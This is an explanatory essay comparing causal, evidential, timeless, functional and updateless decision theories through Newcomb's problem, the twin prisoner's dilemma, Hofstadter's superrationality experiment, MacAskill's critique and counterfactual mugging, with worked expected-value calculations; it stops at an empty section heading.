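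The diagram is the same for Andy and an onlooker. If either thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box, they should think box B is 60% likely to be full. To model a predictor who sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He admits this is somewhat ad hoc. With 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are the familiar $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

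An agent who understands all this can foresee that she will take one box, so she is almost sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to take both boxes, because her confidence depends on her computation returning "one box". If she supposes that it returns "both boxes", she must also suppose that the predictor foresaw this, and she loses her reason for thinking box B is full.

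### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares give the later theory the formula that the TDT paper lacks:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and a is a possible action. G is a graph of what depends on what, including arrows from computations to physical events. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value of V on the supposition that follows the bar. Pearl's *do* marks an intervention, as before, and "argmaxₐ" means "the action a that makes the following quantity largest".

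The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice. On the left it is the action that the agent chooses. On the right, where Yudkowsky and Soares underline P, G and x, it is only the name of a node in her graph. She can name the output without knowing its value, so the definition isn't circular. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 also shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

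In the same notation, CDT reads:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Here the agent intervenes on her physical act and conditions on her observation, whereas in FDT the observation only selects which output she intervenes on. EDT drops the *do* and conditions on both the act and the observation. All three formulas give the same answer whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, as in most ordinary choices.

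FDT's formula is exact only once someone has supplied the graph G. Statisticians can infer causal arrows from experiments, but no one has a comparable method for the arrows that leave a computation. There is also no general theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would hold if a fixed computation had a different output. Step 3 therefore still depends on the judgment of whoever draws the graph.

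Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent can't avoid these counterfactuals by asking, "What if I used a different decision procedure?" In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the procedure that the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to suppose that the predictor's model behaved like the new procedure too, which again means supposing that a fixed computation behaves differently.

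### The chewing-gum problem

EDT also recommends one box, so Newcomb's problem can't show that TDT differs from it. Yudkowsky uses the chewing-gum problem for that. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then traces the difference to a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Gum itself is protective, and in a test tube the saliva it produces kills the bacteria responsible. The second study reports these death rates:

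| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows, but chewers as a group do worse because most of them carry the gene. (The problem goes back to Nozick, and philosophers usually tell it about smoking. Yudkowsky prefers gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and he worries that readers would answer from what they know about the real world.)

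The paper gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers, but these figures are impossible given its own table. Whatever share of each group carries the gene, the death rate must be between 8% and 89% for chewers and between 11% and 99% for abstainers. The error doesn't affect the argument, but a worked example needs consistent numbers, so suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene.

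An agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene, and who follows EDT in its simple form, compares the death rates among people who act each way:

Chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% = 84.95%

Abstain: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% = 15.4%

She abstains, although this can't affect her genes and deprives her of the protection. CDT holds the probability of the gene fixed. If it is 50% whatever she does, the comparison is:

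Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

She therefore chews, and would at any other fixed probability, because chewing is better in both rows. TDT should agree with CDT here, but it would recommend abstaining if the diagram had an arrow from the agent's computation to the gene.

### The nodes E and X

To find the right arrows, Yudkowsky asks how the correlation could have come about. If everybody followed CDT, they would all start chewing once the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene follow EDT in its simple form and abstain. Carriers have a mutation that makes them decide in another way, and they chew. The diagram has a node E for the output of the evidential computation and a node X for the output of the carriers' computation:

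Gene → Act → Abscess

Gene → Abscess

E → Act

X → Act

The act follows X in people who carry the gene and E in people who don't. No arrow leads from the gene to E or X, because the gene affects which computation a person's brain carries out but not the computation's output.

Louie carries the gene, though he doesn't know it, and his deliberation is an instance of X. He compares what happens if X is "chew" with what happens if X is "abstain". If X is "abstain", every carrier abstains. There are still as many carriers, so abstaining is no longer a sign of lacking the gene. Louie should chew, because 89% of carriers die if they chew and 99% die if they abstain. If he hoped that abstaining would make him unlikely to have the gene, he would be imagining that he abstained while other carriers, running the same computation, went on chewing. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist imagines a similar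 mismatch between Andy and his copy.

The figures differ slightly on this diagram. Suppose Louie gives himself a 50% chance of carrying the gene. X controls his act only if he has the gene, and otherwise he follows E and abstains, with an 11% risk. Setting X to "chew" therefore gives a risk of 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%, and setting it to "abstain" gives 55%, as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking version the same way. Their graph has one node for what FDT returns to an agent who likes smoking and another for what it returns to an agent who doesn't, and a lesion determines which node controls the act. An agent who in fact likes smoking gains p × $1,000 by smoking, where p is her probability of having the lesion. But they also call the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. It is also unfair to EDT,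 because an evidentialist who lived among people like herself would see nobody smoke and find no correlation.

That concession is substantial because it leaves the example as only weak evidence that EDT gives bad advice in a situation that could arise. The example still shows that TDT and EDT are different theories.

### Four arguments for these counterfactuals

One of Yudkowsky's four arguments for imagining alternatives this way concerns consistency. He admits that a timeless agent imagines impossible things too. Her computation has only one output, so all but one of the alternatives she considers are logically impossible, but she doesn't know which until she has finished deliberating. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, mathematicians could likewise reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. By contrast, a causal agent who imagines that he and an exact copy of him choose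 differently can see the contradiction at once. The argument is strongest against CDT when the copy is exact. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a mismatch is only improbable, and Yudkowsky has to argue that an agent should give such cases correspondingly little weight.

He also argues that an agent shouldn't treat herself as a special case. Bob, a causal theorist, watches a thousand people play. Whenever somebody takes only box B, Bob correctly predicts that it holds a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he cuts the arrow that made those predictions succeed. A causal theorist can reply, as before, that an intervention is only a tool for comparing options. But TDT has an advantage here, since its agent can use one diagram to both predict and choose, without cutting any arrows.

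Another argument is that agents who imagine their alternatives this way get the million. Two-boxers already have an answer to that, and they can add that one-boxing is a dominated act. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that appealing to dominance isn't neutral between the two sides, because calling one act better "whatever the state of the world" requires deciding what to hold fixed. Two-boxers hold the prediction fixed because CDT does. If we instead hold fixed the link between prediction and choice, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer.

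Yudkowsky's remaining argument, the most unusual, is that only a timeless agent makes predictions that she can test by trying the other act once, out of curiosity. Suppose that abscesses are merely uncomfortable, and that the risk of getting one starts afresh each day. An evidentialist without the gene abstains because she associates chewing with a very high rate of abscesses. If she tried chewing for a few months, her rate would go down. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem expects box B to be empty. If he tried taking only that box, and the predictor foresaw this, he would find a million dollars in it. He could avoid being wrong by revising his forecast once he had decided to experiment, but Yudkowsky objects that we don't let physicists change their predictions when we tell them we are about to run an unusual test. A timeless agent who tries taking both boxes expects $1,000 and gets it.

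Yet Yudkowsky also says that EDT, CDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable. They disagree about acts the agent doesn't perform, and trying an act means performing it. The causal theorist already accepts that a good predictor will foresee the experiment. He would prefer a test in which an unforeseen outside force presses the one-box button, since CDT passes it. If the same force pressed "both boxes" for a timeless agent, she would get $1,001,000 rather than the $1,000 she associates with that act. Each theory passes the test its supporters prefer and fails the other, so the argument from testing seems to assume the point in dispute.

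### The side bet

Yudkowsky also describes a case in which the causal agent is wrong about the consequences of the act he actually performs. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent who thinks his choice has no bearing on the prediction may conclude that the box is 63% likely to be full. Yudkowsky then gives him a third button, which takes both boxes and bets $100 at 5-for-1 that box B is full, so he collects $500 if it is.

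He estimates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the third button. But the predictor left box B empty because it foresaw that he would take both boxes. He leaves with $900, when he could have had $1,000 by taking both boxes without the bet. He lost the $100 because he forecast his own situation badly, so he can't blame the predictor for rewarding irrationality.

Yudkowsky concedes that a causal agent who foresees her own choice will correctly expect $1,000. Some causal theorists, including Skyrms, build this foresight into the decision rule. In deliberational CDT, an agent who notices she is leaning towards an act treats this as evidence about the world, revises her probabilities, and evaluates the acts again. She repeats this until her beliefs and inclinations stop changing.

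If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent assigns probability q to taking one box, her probability that box B is full is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). If this starts at 63%, q is also about 63%. But taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one, so she grows more confident that she will take both. As q falls towards zero, the probability that box B is full falls towards 1%. The bet is worth making only if that probability is above 20%. By the time she has finished deliberating, the bet is worth 0.01 × $500 − $100 = −$95, so she declines it and takes both boxes.

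The side bet therefore counts against causal agents who act on their first estimate, but not against those who deliberate in this way. In Newcomb's problem itself, however, an agent using deliberational CDT still takes both boxes, because doing so looks $1,000 better at every stage of deliberation. The agent usually leaves with only $1,000.

### The tickle defence

The metatickle defence of EDT grew out of a simpler "tickle defence", also due to Eells. Here the tickle is the desire to chew gum. Suppose that noticing this desire makes an agent 95% sure that she carries the gene, and that she stays 95% sure whether or not she chews. Under EDT, she calculates a risk of 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%, if she chews and 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 11%, or about 95%, if she abstains, so she chews.

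The metatickle version of the defence is for an agent who can't detect her own desires. She treats a tentative decision as the evidence and then reconsiders. Yudkowsky objects that this may require abrupt changes in her beliefs about what she will do, and that the process may not end. His larger objection is that the defence also leads to two-boxing. He wants a version of EDT that recommends chewing the gum and taking one box, but he sees no principled reason to use the defence in one problem and not the other.

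The calculator example suggests a reason. Even someone who knew everything about Andy's state at 7:00 would learn from his act what the copy had done, unless she had already worked out the computation's output. An evidentialist might therefore learn by introspection everything her act could reveal about her genes, while her act remained evidence about what a simulation of her does. If so, an evidentialist who allows for logical uncertainty could chew the gum and take one box, and neither problem would be a reason to prefer TDT to EDT.

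Yudkowsky and Soares therefore put more weight on XOR blackmail, a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a demand for $1,000. The predictor sends the demand only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. The demand comes with an explanation of this rule.

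An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that her house is sound and she loses only $1,000, while refusing is evidence of termites and a $1,000,000 loss. Knowing her own desires doesn't change her choice, because the correlation comes from the rule for sending the letter. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, since paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. An agent who reliably pays will receive these letters only when her house is sound, and each one will cost her $1,000.

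## Deciding which other processes share your decision

In the third step of the timeless procedure, an agent draws an arrow from the output of her computation to everything that carries out that computation. Her choice usually depends on this step. In Newcomb's problem, for example, TDT recommends taking one box only if the diagram has an arrow to the prediction. Without that arrow, it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

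When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Ordinary causation is a special case. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the display had been different. A mere correlation, such as two calculators both being pink, doesn't count.

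Yudkowsky and Soares also explain how FDT differs from CDT using the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "see" contains two tokens of one type, the letter "e". A CDT agent supposes a change in one token, her own physical act, while an FDT agent supposes a change in the type, so every token changes with it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) likewise treats all implementations of one function as giving the same result, even in counterfactual suppositions. But an agent first has to work out from observation what depends on her function, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

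### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason the same way. The table shows what the agent receives.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each of them gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. Both get $1,000,000 if it leads them to cooperate and $1,000 if it leads them to defect, so she cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will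 too.

The term "psychological twin" leaves some doubt about how alike the two agents are. That doubt disappears if the agent is a deterministic program and engineers run two copies of it far apart on exactly the same input. Each copy can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, and each wants money only for itself. Neither can influence the other, yet it is logically impossible for them to choose differently. If each has a simulated whiteboard, a copy can make any sentence appear on the other's board by writing it on its own.

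Some philosophers conclude from this case that an agent can control events she doesn't causally influence, and that CDT is therefore wrong. They mean that the agent determines the other copy's choice, not that she changes it. Suppose a copy following CDT is initially 99% sure that the other will defect. It expects $11,000 from defecting and $10,000 from cooperating. But $10,000 is a poor forecast, because if it cooperated, the other copy would too, and it would receive the full million.

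A causal theorist can again reply that she is only comparing what the two acts would cause, but with exact copies she gives weight to outcomes she knows are impossible. The case does not favour TDT over EDT, and it is persuasive because the two programs and their inputs are stipulated to be identical.

### From identical programs to mere resemblance

The strictest test of whether two processes share a decision is whether they run the same program on the same input. If the program is deterministic, their outputs must match, and the agent can use one node for both. In FDT, each possible observation has its own node, so if only one of two twins receives a message that the other has already chosen, their outputs belong to different nodes. The twins may still choose alike, but the agent needs a further reason to think so.

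A slightly looser test requires a proof that the outputs are equal. If an engineer rewrites a program to run faster and proves that the new version always returns what the old one did, one node can still represent both, even though their code differs. The proof must not depend on first working out each program's output. Suppose the twin is replaced with a machine that always cooperates. If the agent cooperates too, anyone who has worked out both outputs can prove that they are equal. But the machine would have cooperated even if she had defected, so she should hold its choice fixed and defect.

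Two systems can also compute the same function by different methods. For example, one calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another might look up the answer in a stored table. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as enough for subjunctive dependence, so a predictor who reasons about the agent on scratch paper can qualify without running the agent's program. An agent may then treat the outputs as equal wherever both systems work correctly. This test covers far more cases than requiring proof would, since nobody can prove much about what a human brain will output, but it requires judging which function each system computes.

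A reliable but fallible predictor's prediction sometimes differs from the agent's act, so the two can't both be outputs of one function on one input. Yudkowsky allows for such errors with an ad hoc arrow from computation to prediction, and FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem does so with a separate variable for whether the predictor is accurate. The agent holds the chance of accuracy fixed while supposing each output in turn, so she can treat the *probability* of each prediction as depending on her output. Drawing such an arrow means assuming that the predictor succeeds by tracking her computation, which a record of 99% accuracy can't establish by itself.

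Statistical resemblance alone is the weakest relation between your decision and another process, and it doesn't justify drawing an arrow from one to the other. For example, a gene that makes people chew gum doesn't compute whether they should chew it.

One way to test a correlation is to ask whether it would survive if the agent chose for an arbitrary reason, such as whether the fiftieth digit of pi is odd. An exact copy with the same input would still choose as she does, but the gene would not change. Failing this test doesn't prove that there is no dependence, because a predictor who relies on knowing her usual motives might fail it and still track her choice when real money is at stake.

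### How likely a shared computation has to be

An agent who can't tell which of these relations holds can still calculate. Let g be the probability that her twin runs her computation. If it doesn't, suppose that the twin chooses independently and cooperates with probability r. The expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: g × $1,000,000 + (1 − g) × r × $1,000,000

Defect: g × $1,000 + (1 − g) × [r × $1,001,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000]

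The second line simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − g) × r × $1,000,000. Subtracting it from the first leaves

$1,000,000 × g − $1,000

so cooperating is better whenever g is above 0.001, or 0.1%. The agent doesn't need to estimate r, because it has dropped out.

The threshold is so low because cooperating costs her $1,000, while the other player's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her. In general, if cooperating costs c and the other player's cooperation is worth b, she should cooperate when g exceeds c/b. The next table keeps the cost at $1,000 and reduces the benefit. A lone cooperator still gets nothing, and a lone defector gets $1,000 more than she would from mutual cooperation.

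| Each player's payoff if both cooperate | Gain over mutual defection | g must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $999,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $99,000 | 1% |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | 10% |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
| $1,100 | $100 | 91% |

With the standard payoffs, an agent can have reason to cooperate even if she is nearly certain that her twin is not running her computation. For the payoffs in the lower rows, she needs a much better idea of what counts as the same computation.

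The formula also covers Newcomb's problem. If a predictor is right with probability p whichever act the agent chooses, her expected payoffs are the same as if the predictor ran her computation with probability g = 2p − 1 and otherwise tossed a fair coin. An accuracy of 99% corresponds to g = 98%, and the break-even accuracy of 50.05% corresponds to g = 0.1%.

A forum post, *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, cautions that a mixture of perfect and random prediction will usually be a poor model of a predictor, because a predictor won't be equally successful with every algorithm. A predictor that has been right about 99% of ordinary players may do much worse with a player who tries to estimate g. The agent therefore can't infer g from the predictor's overall track record. She needs to identify the people who decide as she does and find out how well the predictor does with them.

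### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a one-shot dilemma on twenty friends, which he described in his *Scientific American* column that June and in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He wrote to each friend asking for a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which would serve as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. Players couldn't consult anyone, and Hofstadter told them to aim for as much money as possible for themselves, which the magazine would pay, and not to try to beat the others.

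Hofstadter hoped all the players would cooperate. He argued that if reason alone settles the answer, every rational player must reach the same one, just as a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so he concluded that the answer must be to cooperate, even if the other players' replies are already in sealed envelopes. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if two players each cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

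Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on. Abram Demski and his co-editors note in the Alignment Forum's reference entry on superrationality that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it. They infer the principle that in a symmetric game one should reason as if one controlled the other player's policy. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality that lets agents achieve mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances".

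Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the problem, defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's. Dorothy Denning defected because she would always do at least as well that way. Hofstadter thought some of the cooperators had the wrong reasons. For example, Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan had tossed a coin.

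A person can be a reliable guide to what others will do without her choice determining any of theirs. Scott Buresh's reply illustrates this. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected because he worked out that he would do better that way against such a group. His forecast was very good, but he had used his own mind only as a sample of the group.

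The result shows that bright people can reach different conclusions even when they have just read that they are all about equally bright. The trial was informal and involved one small group of friends, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had told them to disregard guilt and morality. The result also doesn't show that defecting was right. With these payoffs, cooperating earns 3g + 3(1 − g)r dollars per opponent and defecting earns g + (1 − g)(1 + 4r). Cooperating is better when g exceeds (1 + r)/(3 + r), which is between a third and a half, depending on r.

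If all fourteen defectors had been running the same computation, thirteen of each one's nineteen opponents (68%) would have been running it too, more than enough to make cooperation the better output. Several of them gave much the same argument. But Buresh reached his answer through a forecast, and the writer Martin Gardner described an endless regress of guesses about guesses before he defected. The replies don't show whether these were one computation or several that happened to end in D.

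Similar reasoning can also make cooperation harder. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people can each push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. A player who thinks the others choose independently should refrain only if each of them is at least 89% likely to do so. A player's own slight hesitation is evidence that the others are hesitating too, which makes pushing look safer, and all the players can notice this. Hofstadter called it "reverberant doubt" and thought quick reasoners would be more prone to it than slow ones.

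### Predictors who do not model the agent

The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the predictor in Newcomb's problem needn't run or represent anything like the agent's algorithm. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. She might go by how the agent has acted before, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to tempt him into taking it. She only has to do better than chance. He argues that, on the most natural reading, FDT treats all of these as mere statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes. It therefore fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

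Several people replied in the comments below the critique. One, who worked at the institute that published the FDT paper, said that an agent should take one box if the predictor uses features that the agent's choice controls, and both if it uses features that the choice doesn't control, such as nationality. Another pointed out that EDT may give the same result. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English player, an agent who knows she is English learns nothing about the box from her choice, so under EDT she should also take the extra $1,000.

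This reply works when the predictor goes by nationality, but a predictor who goes by past behaviour is harder to classify. If the agent's earlier choices were in problems just like this one, they were arguably earlier runs of the same computation, and an arrow should lead from its output through those choices to the prediction. If they were only habits, there is no such arrow. An unsure agent can use the threshold and take one box if she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the prediction depends on her computation. FDT therefore recommends two boxes in fewer cases than MacAskill suggests, at least when the large prize is a thousand times the small one.

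He also complains that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor uses a simulation or some other method, and the replies don't resolve this. Demski, who defended FDT at length in the same comments, agreed that it seems to recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters would like. He hoped that a better theory of logical counterfactuals would make it do so less often. People who take one box simply because one-boxers get rich have reason to prefer EDT.

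### Small differences that flip the advice

MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. Suppose some physical process, such as a brain lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that somebody examines the lesion, sees that it will make the agent a one-boxer, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to recommending one box, because a person is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter so much.

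The commenter from the institute denied that FDT has to switch here. The person responds to the lesion, and the lesion doesn't depend on the output of the agent's computation, so on the simplest graph FDT recommends taking two boxes in both versions. That seems correct, but in MacAskill's second example the process gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must change FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

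Defenders replied that under any rule that picks the best option, a small change in the inputs will sometimes change the choice. A traveller who finds two hotels almost equally good can switch from one to the other when a price changes by a penny. Demski made the same point about CDT, which can recommend a different option after a slight change in the probability of one causal structure over another.

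The comparison holds only if the value of each option changes gradually. When the traveller switches hotels, the two are almost equally good, so a mistake would do her little harm. In Newcomb's problem, the advantage of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × g − $1,000. If g rises smoothly as the process becomes more like a predictor, the two acts are equally good at g = 0.1%, and switching there is harmless. But if the process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, and she knows which, a tiny change in the process can take g from 0 to 1, and one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse to $999,000 better. The hotel analogy therefore answers MacAskill's objection only if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure where it begins. FDT's defenders still need to explain what the degrees would measure.

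### Which function a physical system computes

MacAskill's deepest objection is that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If "−" means the same on both machines, the foreign one computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If "−" marks a positive number in the foreign convention, both machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes and our interpretations of them. If he is right, whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how someone interprets its symbols, and so does FDT's advice.

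One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns every output of one into the matching output of the other. An agent whose simulation answers in French can treat "deux boîtes" as "two boxes" and reason as before. This answers the example well, because the agent cares whether the predictor fills the box, and the predictor acts on the simulation's output whatever symbols it is in. If the agent's output and the simulation's vary together in one notation, they also vary together in the other.

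The reply doesn't address the more general version of the objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if some mapping links its physical states to the steps of the computation. If mappings can be chosen freely enough, a single system computes a great many functions. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy is isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. When the agent supposes a different output, she would then have to suppose a different economy too, and that difference could outweigh the $1,000,000 in her calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares say they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. Their theory can leave that question open, but it still needs some restriction on which mappings count.

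Demski agreed that a successful account must exclude cases like the economy, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He offered two considerations in FDT's favour. First, anyone who thinks that a mind's experiences depend on which computations its brain performs already needs there to be a fact about which computations those are. Second, Bayesian reasoners already accept that their prior probabilities are partly subjective, so they might accept the same about logical counterfactuals. He conceded that less indeterminacy would still be better.

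Neither consideration supplies the missing restriction. The appeal to minds won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of experience. The appeal to subjectivity allows two agents with the same evidence about a predictor to draw different arrows and make different choices, and FDT provides no way to tell which of them is mistaken. CDT also leaves some room for disagreement about causal arrows, but experiments can often settle it. Demski suggested that experience might teach an agent about logical arrows as well. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would see the simulation match every move, and might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. But this would help with exact copies, where there was already little doubt about the arrows.

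## Choosing an action after an observation or a policy before it

An agent may know exactly what depends on her computation and still be unsure how to use her observations. This hardly matters in the original Newcomb's problem, because she sees nothing relevant to box B before she chooses. If she does learn something relevant first, she can update on it and choose the best action given what she now knows. Or she can consider policies, each of which assigns an action to every possible observation. She would then find the policy that had the highest expected value before she observed anything, and take the action it assigns to her observation. The two methods sometimes lead to different actions.

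A TDT agent updates on her observations before she chooses. In February 2025, Demski added a passage to LessWrong's entry on TDT in which he calls this the theory's fundamental mistake. He explains that a TDT agent considers what depends on her computation's output, but only in the "current branch", the possibilities that still fit what she has seen. A UDT agent also counts what her output does in branches that her observations have ruled out. Demski describes FDT as a general framework that leaves both approaches open. But FDT's formula doesn't condition on the observation, so FDT and UDT lead to the same choice in most of the problems below.

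### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov devised the standard test case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again. She hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, so she couldn't commit to paying in advance. Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel quantum world in which another version of her gets the money.

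Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings her nothing in return.

A CDT agent refuses because paying causes only a loss. An EDT agent also refuses, since she knows that the coin landed tails and paying would only indicate that she will be $100 poorer. A TDT agent can model Omega's prediction as depending on her output, but once she updates on tails, the prediction no longer affects her payoff, so she refuses too, although LessWrong's older wiki called TDT's answer to this problem undefined. Only the UDT agent pays. If Omega were going to return for further rounds, the others might also pay to earn $10,000 later.

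LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* argues that CDT and EDT agents are dynamically inconsistent here, because they would favour the deal if asked beforehand but refuse to pay when the time comes. Philosophers have a standard reply, which is that a "sophisticated" chooser predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She knows she would refuse on tails, so she never makes a plan to pay that she would later abandon. Dai answered, in the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), that such an agent still doesn't endorse her own way of deciding, because if she could rewrite herself before the toss, she would become an agent who pays.

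A symmetric version of the problem makes the case for paying easier to see. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on the other side. Agents who pay on both sides gain $9,900, while those who refuse on both sides gain nothing, so the policy of paying is better however the coin lands and not just on average. Someone who updates can still object that her $10,000 depends on what she would have done on the other side, and that paying now would do nothing but cost her $100.

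### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice has no effect on what she observes, but in two other problems it does. In one, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she is 99% accurate at predicting whether people will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent is now in the city and must decide whether to pay.

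A policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A UDT agent therefore pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they are already safe and would only lose money by paying. The driver usually foresees this and leaves them in the desert.

The other problem is Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

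| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

A UDT agent adopts the policy in the top row, so she leaves the $1,000 behind when she can see the million. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see. EDT recommends one box in the original problem, but here the agent can already see what is in box B, so her act can't be evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, they will almost always find box B empty.

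TDT's recommendation is less clear, because Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives no formal rule for observations. If the agent holds "I am in the city" fixed while she considers each output, she refuses to pay the driver. But she could instead update only her beliefs about things that don't depend on her output, such as how reliable the driver is, and recompute everything that does. She then concludes that if her output were "refuse", she would have been left in the desert, so she pays. LessWrong's entry, in text older than Demski's passage, counts Parfit's hitchhiker among TDT's successes, which fits only the second method. This method also explains how a TDT agent could pay the driver yet refuse Omega. Her rescue depends on her output, but the coin doesn't, so it stays tails whichever output she supposes.

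| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's demand after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| The driver, once in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay, if she recomputes her rescue | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, B full | Take both | Take both | Take only B, if she recomputes its contents | Take only B |

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports on his blog that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class didn't reason as EDT does. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasons for taking one box also applied when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the predictor puts in the million. Like other causal theorists, Schwarz accepts that an agent would be wise to bind herself before the prediction, but he adds that this would turn her later self into an automaton that no longer decides anything.

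### Dai's updateless rule

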